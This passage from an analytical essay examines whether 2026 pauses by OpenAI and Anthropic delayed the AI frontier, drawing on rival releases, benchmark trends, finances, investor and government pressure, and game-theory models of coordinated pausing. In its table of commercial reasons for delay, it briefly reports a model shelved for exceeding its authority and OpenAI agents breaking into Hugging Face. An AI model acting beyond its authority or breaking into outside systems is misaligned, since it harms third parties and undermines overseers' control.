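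If a group of companies all slow down by the same amount, *L* becomes the group's lead over the best developer outside it. Suppose Alder leads Birch by 2 weeks, Cedar by 5 weeks and Dogwood, a foreign developer that never slows down, by 30 weeks. Each developer's total is its own delay plus the number of weeks it was already behind Alder, and the frontier delay is the smallest of these totals.

| Who slows down | Frontier delay if each loses 4.5 weeks | Frontier delay if each loses 40 weeks |
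|---|---|---|
| Birch only | 0 | 0 |
| Alder only | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| Alder and Birch | 4.5 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Alder, Birch and Cedar | 4.5 weeks | 30 weeks |

The two leading companies can produce a short delay by themselves, but if Cedar does not take part in a long one, the frontier delay falls from 30 weeks to 5.

### How large the leads are

Top AI developers now hold the lead for only short periods. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place on the ECI has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024. GPT-4 had led for about a year. Since then, the longest lead has been OpenAI's o1's, at just over three months, and the median has been about seven weeks.

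If the leading company were seven weeks ahead, the 4.5-week delay in the example would set the frontier back by the full 4.5 weeks. But a model's time at the top of the ECI is only a rough guide to its developer's lead. It can end when the same company releases a better model, before any rival has caught up. The ECI also leaves out unreleased models.

The simple model also ignores that progress comes in steps, with each new AI model. Suppose Alder is behind today, but its next model would take first place in January and Birch would catch up seven weeks later. If Alder's model is 4.5 weeks late, it still arrives before Birch's, so the frontier is delayed by the full 4.5 weeks. The effect of a delay therefore depends on the lead the delayed model would have had, not on the company's position when it stops. For Anthropic's postponed run, that lead depends on what its rivals will have built by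 some point in 2027.

Mathur reports that Amodei described the six-week postponement as substantial because leading US companies are often only a few months apart. Amodei put the gap between US and Chinese models at six to twelve months. He has an interest in making the postponement look like a large sacrifice, but other estimates of the Chinese gap are not far from his. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* gives an average lag of seven months since 2023. The Chinese company DeepSeek said in April 2026 that its new V4 model was three to six months behind the leading models, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

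Even a three-month gap is about 13 weeks. If all the leading US developers lost 4.5 weeks together, Chinese developers would probably not catch up, and the frontier would be delayed by the full 4.5 weeks. A joint slowdown of a year could let them catch up, because it would exceed most of these estimates of the gap.

The gap also varies with the task. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI was ahead of Google's best new model on knowledge work in late October. Moonshot planned to let anyone download Kimi K3.1 Pro.

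### Google's releases during Anthropic's delay

Google kept releasing models that autumn, introducing Gemini 4 Argon around the start of October and announcing a stronger model, Carbon, on 28 October. The scores in the table come from Artificial Analysis's overall index. Google reported Neon's score.

| Date in 2026 | Release | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October | Google announces Gemini 4 Carbon, with access for cyber defenders first | 59 |
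| 9 November | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 | 65 |
| 10 November | Google puts Carbon on sale to developers | About the same as in October |
| 12 November | Google releases the faster Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Not comparable, as it is built for everyday tasks |
| 17 November | OpenAI releases GPT-6.2 Astra | 62 |
| 18 November | Google releases Gemini 4 Neon | 61 |

Carbon returned Google to first place in an AI ranking, one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and two ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. PYMNTS's *Google Tops AI Smarts Ranking as OpenAI Slashes Prices* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had led for most of the year, and Tom's Hardware called the model a comeback after months of irregular releases. An estimate of the leaders' advantage over Google based on its public models that summer would probably have been too high.

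Google's Carbon led for 12 days before Anthropic's Fable 5.2 passed it. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* said the frontier had "changed hands again." According to the sale dates in TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), Carbon did not go on general sale to developers until the day after Fable 5.2 overtook it.

Anthropic regained first place during its postponement, with a model it had already trained. Google's releases don't show how far the postponement set Anthropic back, because Google had almost certainly been developing Carbon for months before Anthropic announced the postponement.

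The releases do show that Google was close enough to limit the effect of a halt by Anthropic. The exact gap depends on how much computing power each model may use for a task. Mowshowitz points out in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum setting, and that the top models are tied at 62 at the next setting down.

Frequent releases also don't mean equally fast progress. Neon was Google's fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks, but Artificial Analysis described its improvement over Carbon as small, according to Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*. Much of Neon's appeal was its lower cost.

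If the summer's halts make OpenAI and Anthropic a group that slowed down, Google was probably the best developer outside it. By late October Google was level with them or slightly ahead, so the group had little or no lead to keep a competitor from cancelling out the delay.

### When rivals react

In the model so far, rivals work at the same pace whether or not the leader stops. In practice, a rival may speed up to take the leader's customers, or slow down because it feels less pressure or has fewer ideas to copy. Let *x* be the number of weeks the rival loses because of the leader's halt, negative if it gains time. The frontier delay is then the smaller of *d* and *L* + *x*.

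The next table uses the earlier example, in which Alder loses 4.5 weeks and had a two-week lead over Birch.

| Birch's reaction | *x* | Frontier delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 weeks |
| Works faster and gains 1 week | −1 | 1 week |
| Works faster and gains 3 weeks | −3 | None; the frontier arrives 1 week early |
| Loses ideas worth 1.2 weeks | 1.2 | 3.2 weeks |
| Slows down as much as Alder | 4.5 | 4.5 weeks |

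A halt can therefore bring the frontier forward, but only if the rival gains more time than the leader's whole advantage.

Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published a well-known model of why developers in a race might take fewer precautions. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) describes it. Each competitor has a level of capability, which is how fast it could build transformative AI without precautions. It then chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding disaster. The competitor with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. If there is a disaster, everyone gets nothing.

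Suppose one of two competitors leads by 0.2 in capability. Each values its own safe victory at 1 and the other's safe victory at 0.5. If the leader chooses full safety, the follower can win by choosing a safety level just below 0.8. Its expected value would then be almost 0.8, compared with 0.5 if it lost.

The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety to 0.4. The follower would then have to go below 0.2 to win. That would be worth no more to the follower than letting the leader win, which it values at half of 0.4. The leader therefore wins, but with a 60 percent chance of disaster. With a capability lead of 0.5 or more, it could have won with full safety.

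In this model, a lead gives a company room to be careful. If a company halts for long enough to lose its lead, whichever company is ahead afterwards might have less room to be careful than the previous leader had. But the model has a single winner, and each competitor chooses only once, whereas real developers have repeatedly overtaken each other and can see at least some of each other's decisions.

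*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a bleaker conclusion about races in which the winner gains a large advantage. A company facing an irreversible and dangerous investment should normally wait for more information, but waiting is much less valuable if it could mean coming second. The paper argues that companies may then race no matter how large the potential catastrophe. On this view, a rival would treat Alder's halt as an opportunity to get ahead.

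In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can respond to each other. Both improve their technology at the same speed until they decide to stop for good. Progress raises profits but carries a risk of a disaster that would permanently end both companies' profits. If another month of progress would permanently raise a company's profits by 3 percent and carry a 1 percent risk of disaster, the company continues no matter what its rival does. If it would instead raise profits by 1 percent and carry a 3 percent risk, the company prefers to stop, provided that its rival stops too.

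In the second situation, one company's halt can lead the other to halt too. If each company immediately sees what the other does, one can stop knowing that its rival will notice and then also want to stop. If they are slow to learn what the other has done, each would rather wait for the other to stop first, and they may never stop. If each has too little trust in the other's willingness to stop, the only stable outcome is that both keep racing.

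This suggests that a halt announced immediately, with evidence that outsiders can check, has a better chance of slowing rivals than one disclosed months later. The model may overestimate the effect of the 2026 halts on rivals, though, because those halts were temporary and involved more than two companies. Fudenberg and Koh also assume that everyone agrees on the risk, but Meta's chief executive, for one, does not seem to share Amodei's view.

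There is little direct evidence of how developers react when a rival halts development, but better evidence of how one reacted to rivals' progress. *Google and Anthropic approach LLMs differently* (Lee, 2025) reports that Altman declared a "code red" at OpenAI in December 2025 as Google gained users and Anthropic grew popular with businesses. Tech Trenches' *When Announcements Replace Innovation* claims that OpenAI then released GPT-5.2 two to three weeks ahead of schedule.

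If that is right, OpenAI hurried because it was falling behind. It might then have hurried less if Google had paused, the opposite of what *Strategic Preemption* would predict. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that racing makes opponents more likely to race. That doesn't strictly imply that restraint makes them less likely to, and releasing a model early is different from developing it faster.

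The effect on copying is easier to predict. If Birch gets a fifth of its progress from Alder's published methods and released models, six weeks with nothing new from Alder would delay it by 1.2 weeks. But the effect depends on what the leading company withholds. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 while its pretraining run was on hold, so competitors still had a new model to study.

### Looking for the halts in the ECI

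If the halts of 2026 noticeably slowed the frontier, measures of AI progress might show a dip. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier advanced by about 8 ECI points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards. Its later estimate, with data to early September 2026, is that the frontier has risen in a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024.

That later estimate came too early to show most of the effects. OpenAI had restarted its largest RL run only days before, and the September pause and Anthropic's postponement had not yet happened. A few more months of data might not reveal the effects either, because the expected dip is so small. OpenAI's August and September pauses stopped RL on its leading models for about 25 days in total. Even if they had delayed the frontier by the full 25 days, the dip would be about 1 point.

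The uncertainty in a single score is larger than that. Epoch AI's 90 percent interval for o1 runs from 140.9 to 143.7, and the one for o3 from 145.3 to 148.5. Earlier scores can also shift by a few points when Epoch AI recalculates the index with new models and benchmarks, according to Globaia, a website that displays the index.

Progress was also uneven before there were any halts. Between o1 in December 2024 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025, the record rose by 2 points in 104 days, half the trend rate. OpenAI's o3 then added 2.4 points in 16 days, about four times the trend rate. A dip of 1.3 points below the trend in late 2026 would look much like the ordinary wait for the next model.

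### OpenAI's log-perplexity figures

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The essay gives log-perplexities, where lower is better, for the company's models from GPT-3.5 onward. On OpenAI's main test data, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and the newest models below 0.8. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 37 percent to 40 percent, then to more than 45 percent.

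The improvement was very uneven. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-5.2 scored about the same as GPT-4, which is almost three years older. GPT-4.5, a larger model released between the two, was an exception. Scores began to improve again with GPT-5.3, and OpenAI's next, unreleased model scores better still. According to the Free Press Journal, OpenAI says in a footnote that the improvement accelerated steeply in 2026, mainly because of long-term investment in research and compute and only partly because of automation.

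The halts may have had an effect that OpenAI's figures don't show. The figures measure what models learn in pretraining, but OpenAI mostly halted RL, tests and the use of tools. OpenAI says that chain-of-thought reasoning makes models much more capable without lowering their log-perplexity, so a company could lose a month of RL without any change in these figures.

Part of the acceleration may also be growth that chip shortages had postponed. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that companies had run short of chips for much larger pretraining runs and found cheaper ways to improve their models. GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 specialised chips at the start of 2025, and that a run continuing the earlier trend would have used at least 200,000 of them. If enough chips arrived in 2026,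 pretraining would have improved quickly that year with or without a halt in RL.

The figures also have technical problems. OpenAI calculated them from code in its internal codebase that it had kept out of training, and it concedes that code is a poor guide to the general ability of early models such as GPT-2. Mowshowitz notes that there was little of this test data. He also reports that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement, which Mowshowitz thinks is unlikely but possible.

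OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Log-perplexity is an average per token, so if a new tokenizer splits the same text into 10 percent fewer tokens, a model that predicts the whole text equally well will go from a log-perplexity of 0.91 to 1.01. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the flat years after GPT-4 may hide some real progress, and the sharp improvement in 2026 may look more exceptional than it was.

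The score also has a lower limit, because some text is unpredictable even to a perfect model, but OpenAI doesn't know what that limit is. Mint's *Explained* reports OpenAI's warning that smaller gains will correspond to larger leaps in intelligence as models approach it. A drop of 0.02 in 2026 may therefore reflect a larger gain in intelligence than the same drop in 2023, which makes it hard to convert a change in the score into weeks of delay.

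Comparisons between companies are harder still, because each uses its own training data and tests. The one exception so far is Microsoft, which tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data and got 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAIがAIの進化を測る内部指標「パープレキシティ」を公開* (2026). If more companies did this and dated their results, outsiders could estimate how far one company's base model was ahead of another's before release. Anthropic has published no such figures, though its postponed pretraining run is the one delay that ought to show up in them.

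### What would have happened without the halts

Better data would still not show how fast AI would have advanced if nobody had stopped. Suppose that without halts, AI's growing help with research would have raised the frontier's pace from 15 to 18 ECI points a year, or 9 points in half a year. If halts delayed the frontier by 4.5 weeks during that time, it would gain about 7.4 points, or 14.9 a year. The graph would show the old trend continuing, although the halts had delayed progress by more than a month. Conversely, a dip caused by a chip shortage or a failed training run could be mistaken for the effect of a halt.

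One way around this is to compare companies that halted with companies that did not. Google seems the natural comparison for OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026, and it gained on both that autumn. But with so few developers, one strong model can decide the result, and Carbon was probably well advanced before the summer's halts. Google may also have sped up in response to the halts. If so, the comparison would overstate how much they slowed OpenAI and Anthropic, and Google's faster work would have reduced the delay to the frontier.

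## Investors, customers and governments

A developer that slows down can lose customers to rivals, while many of the benefits go to others, including a public that faces less danger without paying the company for it. How long a company can delay therefore depends partly on what investors, customers and governments reward or punish.

### What waiting costs

Anthropic has committed to years of spending on computing power, mostly under contracts it cannot cancel. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* lists up to $120.5 billion for SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) under terms running into 2029, and at least $110 billion for Amazon by 2036. Mowshowitz quotes the Wall Street Journal's figures for other suppliers: $111 billion for Google, up to $86 billion for Nscale and Lambda, and $31 billion for Microsoft. These contracts total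 about $459 billion. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* gives a total of $475 billion, while Mowshowitz puts it at roughly $800 billion.

The SpaceXAI contract alone will cost about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. If those chips sat idle for six weeks, Anthropic would waste about $4.3 billion. But a company that postpones pretraining can use the chips to serve customers, run smaller experiments or do safety research. Anthropic was short of computing power earlier in the year, so postponing a run could even increase its sales at first.

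The larger cost comes later, when the next model would have gone on sale.

| Anthropic's finances in 2026 | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, January to March | $4.7 billion | Press report |
| Revenue, April to June | $11.6 billion | Press reports and prospectus |
| Revenue, July to September | $17.0 billion | Unaudited |
| Operating loss, July to September | $0.6 billion | Unaudited |
| Annualised revenue, end of October | $81 billion | Estimate by the broker GF Securities |
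| Cash and short-term investments, 30 June | $131.7 billion | Prospectus |

Anthropic's revenue grew by 147 percent in the second quarter but by only 47 percent in the third, according to *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026), an article on a German investor site. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared poorly with its rivals', though he also mentions customers' concerns about data retention and a possible summer lull. If he is right, customers move quickly when a developer falls behind.

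Suppose a new model would add $1 billion a week to sales. If it arrived 4.5 weeks late, the company would lose $4.5 billion in sales, about a quarter of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. It would lose more if some customers switched permanently to a competitor.

Anthropic can afford a loss of that size, especially after raising $81 billion from its listing. A year's delay would be much harder to afford, because most of the company's revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed. Anthropic warned investors that slower-than-expected growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default on its financing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

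The suppliers get paid either way. Google is unusual because it supplies Anthropic, competes with it and owns shares in it. If Anthropic slows down, Google may win some of its customers but lose money on its stake.

A company that delays can also lose staff. Researchers who want to work on the newest models may leave, and those paid partly in shares lose money if the share price falls. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) reports that existing shareholders will be able to sell up to 303 million Anthropic shares from 15 December, worth about $32 billion at the closing price on 30 November. Any employees among them may then find it easier to leave. But Jacob Coxon resigned because he thought the industry was moving too fast, so slowing down could also persuade some people to stay.

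### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold its shares at $83 each, and they began trading on 19 November. The Associated Press called the sale the largest initial public offering on record. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance its shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this might lead some investors to value the shares less.

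The founders' votes prevent other shareholders from blocking a delay, but those shareholders can still sell their shares. That could lower the share price, which would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and to pay staff in shares.

Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge* advised investors to check whether stronger safeguards could slow releases or limit what Anthropic earned from its best models. In its prospectus, Anthropic disclosed the postponed pretraining run and said it regularly has to judge whether a model is safe enough to release. It also warned that it might discover a dangerous ability after release and have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense."

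Anthropic warned that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. The warning suggests that rapid development could become a business risk.

But Anthropic also gave investors a reason to want speed. As Mowshowitz reads the prospectus, Anthropic's central business plan is to use AI to build better AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. A month later, Amodei called full recursive self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" (Freedom Bunker, *Skynet With A Press Office*, 2026). The two positions are compatible if people stay involved in the research. Even so, investors who bought shares because of the business plan may dislike the 60-to-90-day waiting period that Amodei wants the law to impose.

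Companies write risk warnings partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic's warnings show what it thinks could happen but are weak evidence of how much money it would give up for safety. They may still make delay easier, since shareholders would find it harder to claim that the company had misled them.

### The share price on 30 November

When Amodei announced the details of the delay, Anthropic's shares rose from $91.88 to $106.45. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* reports that this added about $190 billion to the company's market value, bringing it to nearly $1.42 trillion. The shares may have risen because investors expected a more careful company to have less trouble with regulators.

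Index funds had to buy that day, but there were other reasons to buy. Investors were expecting an announcement from Anthropic about encryption. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports rumours of a breakthrough in defeating encryption. Anthropic had not confirmed the rumours, and some experts considered them overblown. There was also speculation that November's revenue had beaten expectations.

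Investors could also have taken part of the main news into account before the shares were listed, because Anthropic had disclosed in October that it had postponed the run by more than a month. The price was already volatile before Amodei published his essay. Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) described a 6 percent fall before the market opened on the second day of trading. The shares then rose 24 percent between their low on 25 November and the close two days later.

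At most, the evidence shows that investors did not visibly punish the delay. If Anthropic postponed the run again in January, on a day without other important news, analysts could test this better by comparing its share price with those of other AI companies.

### OpenAI stays private

OpenAI decided not to go public in 2026. In June, the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reported that analysts thought the first company to do so might have a decisive advantage, because investors might not want two large offerings at once. A company competing to go public first has a reason to avoid any delay that would make it look weaker than its rival while both are raising money.

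While it stays private, OpenAI has no daily share price and does not have to publish a prospectus, but it still needs investors to fund its growth. A few large backers who refuse to join the next funding round may have more influence than thousands of small shareholders.

OpenAI halted important work in August and September as a private company, and Anthropic delayed a training run while preparing to go public. One example of each is not enough to tell which situation makes delay easier.

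### Commercial reasons to be careful

Slowing down can also be good for business. A company may keep customers by fixing an unreliable model before release, or avoid a lawsuit by holding back a dangerous one. Several of the delays in 2026 at least partly fit this explanation.

| Commercial concern | Closest example of a delay | How strong the link is |
|---|---|---|
| Customers want reliable systems | OpenAI reportedly shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it exceeded its authority | The fault was both a commercial problem and a safety problem |
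| Thieves could steal the model | Anthropic postponed pretraining partly to protect weights and intellectual property | Strong, since Anthropic gave this as a reason |
| Another security failure could follow | OpenAI paused RL after its agents broke into Hugging Face | Strong, though early evidence about Astra also contributed |
| Victims could sue | Meta delayed a Muse launch | Weak, since Zuckerberg mentioned liability only as a general incentive |
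| Insurers could refuse cover | None of the delays described so far | No evidence |

Security has the best record. This makes sense because a stolen model hurts its developer directly, while the victims of a cyberattack or a biological weapon may never have done business with the company.

Large customers could exert similar pressure. The New Republic reports that two business customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, so ignoring them would be costly. Amodei says customers, like recruits, sometimes push companies towards responsible practices, but he gives no example. But a business customer may care more about whether an agent deletes its files than about whether the same model could help someone attack a power grid.

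Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm to others, and CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic told investors it could face lawsuits over harm caused by its models. But a company cannot lose more than it is worth. If a model had a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion of damage, the expected damage would be $50 billion, but a company worth $1.4 trillion would expect to lose at most $14 billion. A $20 billion delay that removed the danger would benefit the public, but the company would be better off releasing the model immediately.

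Insurance could help if insurers charged careless developers more or refused to cover them. That works less well for the largest risks. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. If nobody will insure against such a disaster, no premium will reflect how likely each company is to cause one.

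Reputation is a stronger incentive for a company that markets itself as careful. Shortly before Anthropic's listing, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety declared that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab. On the day of the listing, more than 100 protesters outside Anthropic's headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Anthropic had disclosed the postponement by then, so these protests did not cause it, although earlier criticism might have contributed.

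A company's reputation also depends on how its rivals behave. Anthropic told investors that a serious incident at any frontier developer could lead to a public backlash and sweeping regulation. This shared risk gives each company a reason to want the others to be careful, but it reduces the benefit of being careful alone.

### Pressure from governments

The US government has punished Anthropic for restricting how customers use its models. In February 2026, Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Anthropic had refused to allow every lawful use because those uses would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Department of War also designated the company a "supply-chain risk."

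Anthropic went to court, and in August a federal district court largely sided with the company and ruled that the government had retaliated against it. An appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic asked for another hearing. Nolan reports that Anthropic warned investors the dispute could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

The dispute was about how the military could use AI, not how fast Anthropic developed it. Still, other developers may conclude that they can lose government business by setting a safety limit. The damage to Anthropic's total sales appears limited so far, since its third-quarter revenue was about 12 times that of a year earlier.

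Trump has also spoken against slowing down. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House Accord, the Associated Press reported that he had vowed never to "stifle" AI. OpenAI was then nine days into a training pause and did not resume until 1 October. His opposition did not end that pause, but it may reduce the chance of a law that slows the whole industry.

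Other officials instead sought more oversight after the summer's incidents. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, and a British parliamentary committee called for a comprehensive AI law and a single regulator. Like California's lawsuit and the European Commission's requests for information, these steps set no limit on the pace of development. But they made the consequences of another incident worse for companies, which gives them a reason to delay work they cannot control.

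### The argument from China

Amodei rejects a general pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He fears that if American developers stop and Chinese ones continue, the pause could shift power to a government he trusts less and still not make AI safer.

This argument counts more against a long delay than a short one. If Chinese developers are six to twelve months behind, as Amodei estimates, a six-week delay by all the American leaders would use up between 12 and 23 percent of that gap. The waiting period he wants could use up more. If each new model doubled the speed of research, waiting 90 days before using it would set its developer back 45 days. After four such models, American developers would have lost about six months.

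This calculation assumes that Chinese developers keep their pace. If they rely on copying American models, an American delay would slow them too. Better security could also protect the American lead, because finishing a model six weeks sooner gives no advantage if a rival state steals it immediately.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, draws the opposite conclusion from the short lead. Writing for the AI Futures Project, he argues that making the risk very small would require slowing down for many years, far longer than the United States could while staying ahead. He thinks the country should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind.

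Amodei and Lifland agree that losing to China would be dangerous. They disagree about how quickly researchers can learn to control very capable AI, and about whether an American pause would encourage China to negotiate or help it catch up.

### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics accuse the leading developers of regulatory capture, saying they use safety to shape rules that protect them from competition. A large company can afford lawyers and auditors and can wait for months, while a newcomer may run out of money.

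In October 2025, David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing such a strategy by spreading fear. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has warned that the same kind of campaign could drive out openly available models. After Amodei's November essay, Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video start-up Argil, argued that incumbents would get to write rules for companies with "armies of lawyers" and then shut others out. Freedom Bunker reports that he also objected to giving officials so much power over AI without a plan to keep them in check.

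Hours after Amodei published the essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people AI systems could become, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). A critic would see two market leaders asking for limits on the same day as an attempt to preserve their position, but it could equally mean that both had concluded the danger was real.

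Supporters reply that the rules exempt small developers. California's SB 53 imposes its fullest duties only on companies that have annual revenue above $500 million and have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Mynavi News reports that Amodei's proposals cover companies developing AI at or near the frontier. Neither would apply to an ordinary start-up that builds products with someone else's model.

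This reply answers the claim that the rules would crush small businesses in general, but it is less convincing for a company trying to become a frontier developer. If such a company had enough money for six months, a 90-day wait could use up half of it. However, Amodei's waiting period would apply to models significantly more powerful than earlier ones, so it might restrict the leaders while letting a newcomer catch up.

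*What could be more topical on the EAF*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes nearly the reverse accusation, that Anthropic publicly supports strong oversight while lobbying against independent agencies and against enforcement before harm occurs. It also disputes a claim by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark that New York's RAISE Act would hurt small companies. If the post is right, Anthropic used concern for small companies to argue for weaker rules on itself.

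A company can sincerely fear a danger and still profit from the rules meant to prevent it, so its motives are hard to establish. The details it lobbies for are better evidence. A company seeking protection would probably want a federal law that overrides stricter state rules and shields it from lawsuits. Amodei publicly asks instead for states to be free in many areas to go further than federal law, and for companies that follow the rules to remain liable if they fail to take reasonable care. Records of private lobbying would show whether Anthropic also asks for this when negotiating the text of a bill.

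Investors' reactions could provide further evidence. If news of a stricter law regularly raised the value of established developers and made it harder for newcomers to raise money, this would show that investors expected the law to limit competition. Share prices on 30 November are not enough to tell whether they do. Shares in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday fell that day, but Mynavi News links the falls to Amodei's statement that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own.

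Once the rules have been in force for a few years, researchers could compare developers just above and below the $500 million revenue threshold. If promising companies repeatedly stopped growing just short of it, or sold themselves to larger rivals to avoid compliance costs, the rules would be protecting incumbents, whether or not anyone intended that.

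## Limits agreed between developers

A developer gives up much less by slowing down if its rivals do the same. But each of them could then take the lead by continuing at full speed, so an agreement lasts only if the developers would rather keep it than break it.

### When slowing down pays

In the table below, the first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to Alder, and the second is its value to Birch, counting both profit and safety. The numbers are invented.

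| | Birch slows | Birch continues |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Alder continues | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company gets 1 more by continuing than by slowing down, whatever the other does. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by slowing down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, which Axios used in July 2026 to describe the AI companies' position. Trust can't solve it, because Alder would do better by continuing even if it were certain that Birch would slow down.

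The second table changes one thing. Continuing while the other company slows is now worth 2 instead of 4.

| | Birch slows | Birch continues |
|---|---|---|
| Alder slows | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Alder continues | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each company now prefers to slow down if it is sure the other will. If Alder thinks Birch will slow down with probability *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* to Alder and continuing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). Slowing is better when *p* is above one half.

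*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) identifies five factors that make developers more likely to cooperate. Each corresponds to a change in the tables.

| Factor | Possible cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Less to gain by continuing alone | Customers or regulators punish a company that breaks a shared standard | If 4 falls to 2, the first game becomes the second |
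| More to gain by slowing together | Safety research makes good use of the time | If 3 rises to 5, the first game becomes one like the second |
| Less to lose by slowing alone | A company has a long lead or plenty of cash | If 0 rises to 0.5 in the second game, Alder needs to be only one-third sure of Birch |
| More trust | Inspectors confirm that the other company has slowed | *p* rises, which helps only in the second game |
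| More harm if both continue | An accident shows that the danger is real | If 1 falls to −1 in the second game, slowing is best whatever the other does |

Greater danger helps less in the first game. If the value of both continuing falls to −1, each company will slow down if the other continues, but will continue if the other slows down. Each then has a reason to keep going and wait for the other to slow down.

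Anthropic and OpenAI both say they are in the second game. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow or pause if other developers near the frontier verifiably did the same. OpenAI complains that it has to make safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. But in both tables each company does better when the other slows down, so a company that secretly meant to continue could say the same things. Felstead notes that tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no developer paused.

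### Coordinated pausing

The most detailed plan for a joint halt is *Coordinated pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023), which proposes that when one developer finds a dangerous ability in a model, all developers with similar models stop work on them.

Suppose Alder tests its newest model and finds that the model can break into well-protected computer systems. Alder stops training it and postpones any further training runs. It also stops developing and selling similar models, limits access to those already on sale, and publishes no related research. Alder then tells the other developers, directly or through an auditor or regulator, and Birch takes the same steps with its own similar models. During the pause, Alder isolates the model, guards it against theft, finds out why it failed the tests, and tries to make it safer. Work resumes only when the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

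Unlike an ordinary safety framework, this plan has a developer tell the others what it discovered. Reporting a discovery would help Birch catch up if Alder paused alone, but Alder has less reason to hide what it found if Birch has to pause too.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, and Felstead assesses the risk that each would break competition law.

| Version | Why a developer would pause | Main weakness | Legal risk |
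|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Any developer can refuse | Low, because each decides for itself |
| Agreement | It has promised the others | Developers that haven't signed can continue | High |
| Shared auditor | Its contract with the auditor requires it | Everything depends on one auditor's access and judgment | Lower, but still real |
| Legal requirement | The law requires it | A legislature has to pass the law, and foreign developers may be out of reach | Largely disappears |

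All four versions need a danger threshold, which Alaga and Schuett leave for others to set. It has to be high enough that pauses are rare but low enough to catch every model that could do severe harm. Alaga and Schuett also do not define which models count as similar. If similarity means the same design and size, Birch could continue with a differently built model that is just as good at hacking. If it means the same test results, Birch has a reason not to run the test.

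Alaga and Schuett want participating developers not to publish the weights of frontier models, because nobody can recall weights after publication. That would rule out Moonshot's plan to publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro.

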